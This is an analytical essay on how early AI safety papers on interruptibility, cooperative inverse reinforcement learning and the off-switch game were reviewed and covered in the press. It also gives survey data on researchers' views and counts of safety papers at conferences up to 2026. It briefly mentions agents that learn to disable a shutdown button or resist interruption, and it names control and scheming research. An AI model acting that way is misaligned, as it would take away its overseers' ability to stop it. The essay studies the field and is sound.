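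More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different expectations about what machine-learning researchers believed in 2016 and what conferences accepted afterwards.

### The red button in the news

Journalists treated the interruptibility paper as being about dangerous machines. ITPro's *Google's big red button should stop AI becoming too powerful* described a "way of stopping robots from ruling humanity". eWeek's *Google, Oxford Researchers Study Way to Stop AI Systems From Misbehaving* (2016) mentioned HAL 9000, the murderous computer in "2001: A Space Odyssey". Myers (2016) began the World Economic Forum article *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence* with a Will Smith film about a robot uprising. Popular Science's *Google Considers Making A “Big Red Button” To Stop Dangerous A.I* introduced the Future of Humanity Institute as the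 research institution of the "A.I. doomsayer" Nick Bostrom.

El Mhamdi and colleagues complained that such stories missed the point, but the button came from Orseau and Armstrong's abstract, in which an agent learns to disable it. Some reporters also understood the problem. Business Insider's *Google has developed a 'big red button'* explained that the aim was to keep agents from learning to stop people taking control. Motherboard's *Google researchers have come up with an AI kill switch* described how the method temporarily changes the agent's behaviour so that the agent seems to have chosen to stop.

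Motherboard then wrongly concluded that a safely interruptible AI is one that people can always shut down, "no matter what". The paper doesn't guarantee this, because its agents must sometimes ignore the button to keep learning.

The EPFL researchers were no more restrained in publicizing their own work. *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?* (Brouet, 2017), a university press release, quoted Alexandre Maurer as saying that they could use their method "with the Terminator and still have the same results". El Mhamdi compared deleting interrupted steps to the memory-wiping flash in "Men in Black". Rachid Guerraoui said that AI "will always seek to avoid human intervention", although the group's own paper names Q-learning as an algorithm that, on its own, doesn't learn to avoid it. The release also describes the 2016 solution as weighting the robot's reward by the chance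 of rain, but Orseau and Armstrong did not change the reward.

None of this coverage can have affected the reviewers of the interruptibility paper, because UAI accepted it on 6 May 2016 and the Oxford Martin School's announcement, *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016), is dated 8 June. The coverage did give outsiders a mistaken idea of what UAI had accepted, since it described an emergency stop rather than the theorem about off-policy learning that the reviewers had read.

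### What machine-learning researchers thought in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives better evidence of researchers' opinions. It reports a survey of people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, another large machine-learning conference. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 replied. The survey ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016, and UAI accepted "Safely Interruptible Agents" in the survey's first week.

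The survey quoted part of Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced system will pursue the objective people give it, which may not be what they want, and asked whether the argument pointed at an important problem.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 11% |
| No, not an important problem | 19% |
| Yes, a moderately important problem | 31% |
| Yes, an important problem | 34% |
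| Yes, among the most important problems in the field | 5% |

So 70% of respondents thought the problem at least moderately important, which makes it unlikely that the field regarded it as nonsense. But when Grace and colleagues asked how valuable it was to work on the problem now, compared with other problems in the field, 63% said it was less valuable or much less valuable, and only about 8% said it was more valuable.

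The respondents' forecasts probably explain part of the gap. Taken together, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, and half of them thought the argument for an "intelligence explosion" was probably wrong. Someone with those views can agree with Russell and still think the work can wait. But the median respondent still put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%, and 48% wanted society to give more priority to reducing AI's risks.

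People disagreed in public about what experts believed. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a report on a survey from 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote that some people ignored these issues or considered them science fiction. In September 2016, MIT Technology Review ran the headline "No, the experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity" (cited in *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The survey by Grace and colleagues doesn't fit that headline well, but it doesn't show that the field was alarmed either.

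The sample has some weaknesses. Respondents were on average 8.6 years into their careers, compared with 11.1 for a sample of people who didn't reply, and they had fewer citations. Grace and colleagues considered these differences small. They left the survey's topic out of the invitation so that people with strong views about AI risk would not be especially likely to answer. Each respondent saw only a random selection of the questions, so fewer than 352 people gave an opinion on Russell's argument.

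Thirty percent of respondents called Russell's problem unimportant or unreal. If the four NIPS reviewers of the cooperative IRL paper had been a random sample of the respondents, the chance that at least one of them held that view would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Reviewers are not a random sample, since conferences try to match them to the subject. Still, some reviewers of these papers very likely thought long-term risk was a weak motivation and didn't say so.

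### Good problems, whatever the motive

The papers' later history also suggests that reviewers were judging the formal problems. If the acceptances of 2016 and 2017 had come from a new conviction about long-term risk, more safety papers should have followed fairly soon. The four NIPS 2017 papers on human preferences, inverse reward design, repeated IRL and interruptible groups of agents made up 0.6% of that year's programme. In 2019, only 0.3% of the papers accepted at the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (9 of 2,701) were about safety, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, an online analysis in which a language model classified papers by title and abstract.

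The comparison is rough because the criteria differ, and the classifier would miss papers like the one on the grain of truth, which gave no safety motive. Nobody knows how many safety papers were submitted in 2019, so the low numbers may reflect a shortage of researchers rather than unwilling reviewers. Still, the early acceptances were not followed by a surge of safety papers at these conferences.

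Some academics recall harsher attitudes than the survey results suggest. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

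The survey and the recollections can both be right, because respondents judged an argument attributed to Russell, a famous computer scientist, while Krueger and Saphra describe attitudes to a community. A reviewer could find Russell's argument sensible and still avoid the people who talked about it most. That reviewer would have had little reason to object to an anonymous paper about Markov decision processes.

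The papers' formal problems can't fully explain why they were accepted, though. "The Off-Switch Game" opened with Turing's fear of intelligent machines and IJCAI still accepted it, so the reviewers at least tolerated the subject. They may not have shared the fear, but knowing that they tolerated the subject would have helped a doctoral student decide whether she could work on safety without hurting her career.

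### Well-known co-authors

Russell and Pieter Abbeel helped write both the cooperative IRL and off-switch game papers, and other safety papers had equally established co-authors. Blind review was meant to keep their names from influencing the decision, but any reviewer who had seen a preprint knew who wrote it. The cooperative IRL preprint was in circulation by June 2016, six months before NIPS met, and the off-switch preprint was public nine months before IJCAI.

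At NIPS 2017, papers posted online were accepted somewhat more often if reviewers had seen them there. Recognition is unlikely to explain the entire difference, and about two thirds of the papers that reviewers had seen were still rejected. UAI also accepted Orseau and Armstrong's paper, though they had no co-author of Russell's standing in the field.

Senior researchers probably helped more before submission. In a 2023 post quoted by Transformer, Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at machine-learning conferences. One was "We don't know how to write ML papers." Russell and Abbeel had been writing such papers for years, and they knew which existing theory a new problem resembled and what reviewers would want proved.

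Their names also mattered after acceptance, once they were public. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), written from outside the field, mentions "high-profile endorsements" from Russell and Bostrom before describing AI safety as still a nascent research community. A main-track paper with a textbook author's name on it gave younger researchers something respectable to cite.

### Writing for reviewers

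Hadfield-Menell's remark about what could get through peer review in 2015 is the most direct evidence that authors adjusted their work. But the remark is about a motivation he left out of the text, and it doesn't show whether he would otherwise have chosen a different problem.

An earlier version of the off-switch work survives, which allows a partial check on whether the research was narrowed to suit reviewers. In his slides for MIRI's colloquium, Hadfield-Menell quoted a definition of corrigibility that goes well beyond shutdown, while the published paper covers only whether a robot will let a person switch it off. Much of the narrowing seems to have come from the decision to prove something, rather than from a wish to satisfy reviewers. The slides already contained the paper's main results, and he presented them to an audience that needed no persuading about long-term risk. Soares and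 colleagues also relied on small formal models in "Corrigibility", although they wrote it for a workshop on AI and ethics.

There are stronger signs of selection across the field as a whole. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* sorted 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026 by topic:

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 |
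| Scalable oversight | 164 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Agent foundations | 27 |
| Control | 9 |
| Model organisms | 5 |

Control research and model organisms are prominent in safety research but almost absent from these conferences. Control research looks for ways to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm, and model organisms are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the result. By contrast, interpretability and alignment training, which are also useful to people with no interest in long-term risk, make up nearly half the total.

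*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that unwritten peer review norms and the tracks named in a conference's call for papers influence what evidence researchers produce. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists also limit what can be said in mainstream computer science publications. If they are right, safety papers may have been acceptable partly because they did not challenge the industry's power. This is hard to test on the papers of 2016 and 2017, because few of them had any reason to discuss industry.

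The missing topics could have causes other than reviewers. Control and model organisms are fairly new subjects, and many people who work on them never submit to a conference. The other reasons on Krueger's list were that researchers already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to submit. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers very slow for work on the newest models.

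### How good a test peer review is

Some people who skip conferences think they lose little by doing so. Reviewing is unpaid and difficult, and Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly hand it to ChatGPT, a practice ICML has condemned in its publication rules. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, says that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter already. On this view, acceptance adds little information and arrives late. Sharing papers on Twitter also undermines blind review, since a reviewer who has seen a paper there has probably seen who wrote it.

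Others worry about AI safety research that lacks outside reviewers. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They found that it sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Conference papers were therefore only one way the field gained influence, and possibly not the main one. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes from their study the concern that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and could think too much alike. It proposes formal rules, such as publicly sharing research materials and documenting attempts to break a system, so that outsiders can challenge the field's claims.

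The publication Transformer, whose main funder is the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gives examples of the drawbacks. Language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with academic venues. Other critics compare studies of "scheming" AI systems to the ape-language research of the 1970s, when scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into what they saw.

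The reviewers of 2016 and 2017 offered some protection against the first of these faults, because they knew the earlier work on preference learning and asked Christiano's group what was new. They offered less against the second, because they hardly discussed whether a powerful machine would resist shutdown or pursue the wrong goal. A referee can approve a theorem about an off switch without having a view on that question, so acceptance did not test the long-term argument.

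### Safety at conferences in 2025 and 2026

In 2021, *AI Development for the Public Interest* could still report that AI safety had no conference of its own, although workshops and panels on it had become regular events at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI. Growth in accepted papers came later. These are the counts from *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together:

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
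|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The share rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT had made language models widely familiar. The conferences have also grown much larger. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions, eight times as many as NIPS in 2016, and accepted 5,355 papers. A single safety paper at one of these conferences is now very weak evidence of the field's standing.

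Researchers' opinions have shifted less than the counts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 54% of respondents called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field. In 2016, 39% chose the top two answers, though the wording was slightly different. The share who thought the problem was harder than others in the field rose from 33% to 57%, but respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on.

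AAAI has given the subject more formal recognition than the other conferences have. Its 2025 proceedings included 586 pages from a special track on AI alignment, and it has kept the track since. In its call for the 2026 conference, AAAI said the track was meant to put alignment problems "on the same level" as work on making AI more capable. Authors could choose "superintelligence" as a keyword. For 2027, AAAI replaced that keyword with "recursive self-improvement" and kept one for corrigibility. Ten years earlier, none of the NIPS and IJCAI keywords on the cooperative IRL and off-switch papers had referred to such topics. Dylan Hadfield-Menell is one of the two chairs of the 2027 track.

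The track also has its own review criteria. Reviewers must ask whether a paper addresses a problem central to developing safe AI systems aligned with human values, and whether it engages with earlier alignment research, so they can't leave a safety paper's purpose aside as reviewers could in 2016. But authors have to choose between the alignment track and the main track, and AAAI doesn't transfer papers between them. A paper in the alignment track has therefore not competed with ordinary AI research as "The Off-Switch Game" did.

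The label has also become broad. The 2026 proceedings of the AAAI alignment track contain 106 papers. Some are close to the concerns of 2016, such as "Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends" and "Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight". Others are about diagnosing melanoma, writing Chinese essays or attacking models that predict stock prices. The conference also gave an hour to talks on "Safety, Oversight, and Governance of Advanced AI Systems", including incident reporting and ways to detect flawed reasoning (AAAI, *AIA track oral talks 1*, 2025).

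Most safety papers now come from people with no visible tie to the organisations that started the field. Of the nine papers from 2019 in the count above, five had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text had one, or 16%. The analysis probably misses about a tenth of such links, too few to change the result much. It can't show how many of the other authors worry about long-term risk and how many study jailbreaks or reward models because these are now ordinary topics in machine learning.
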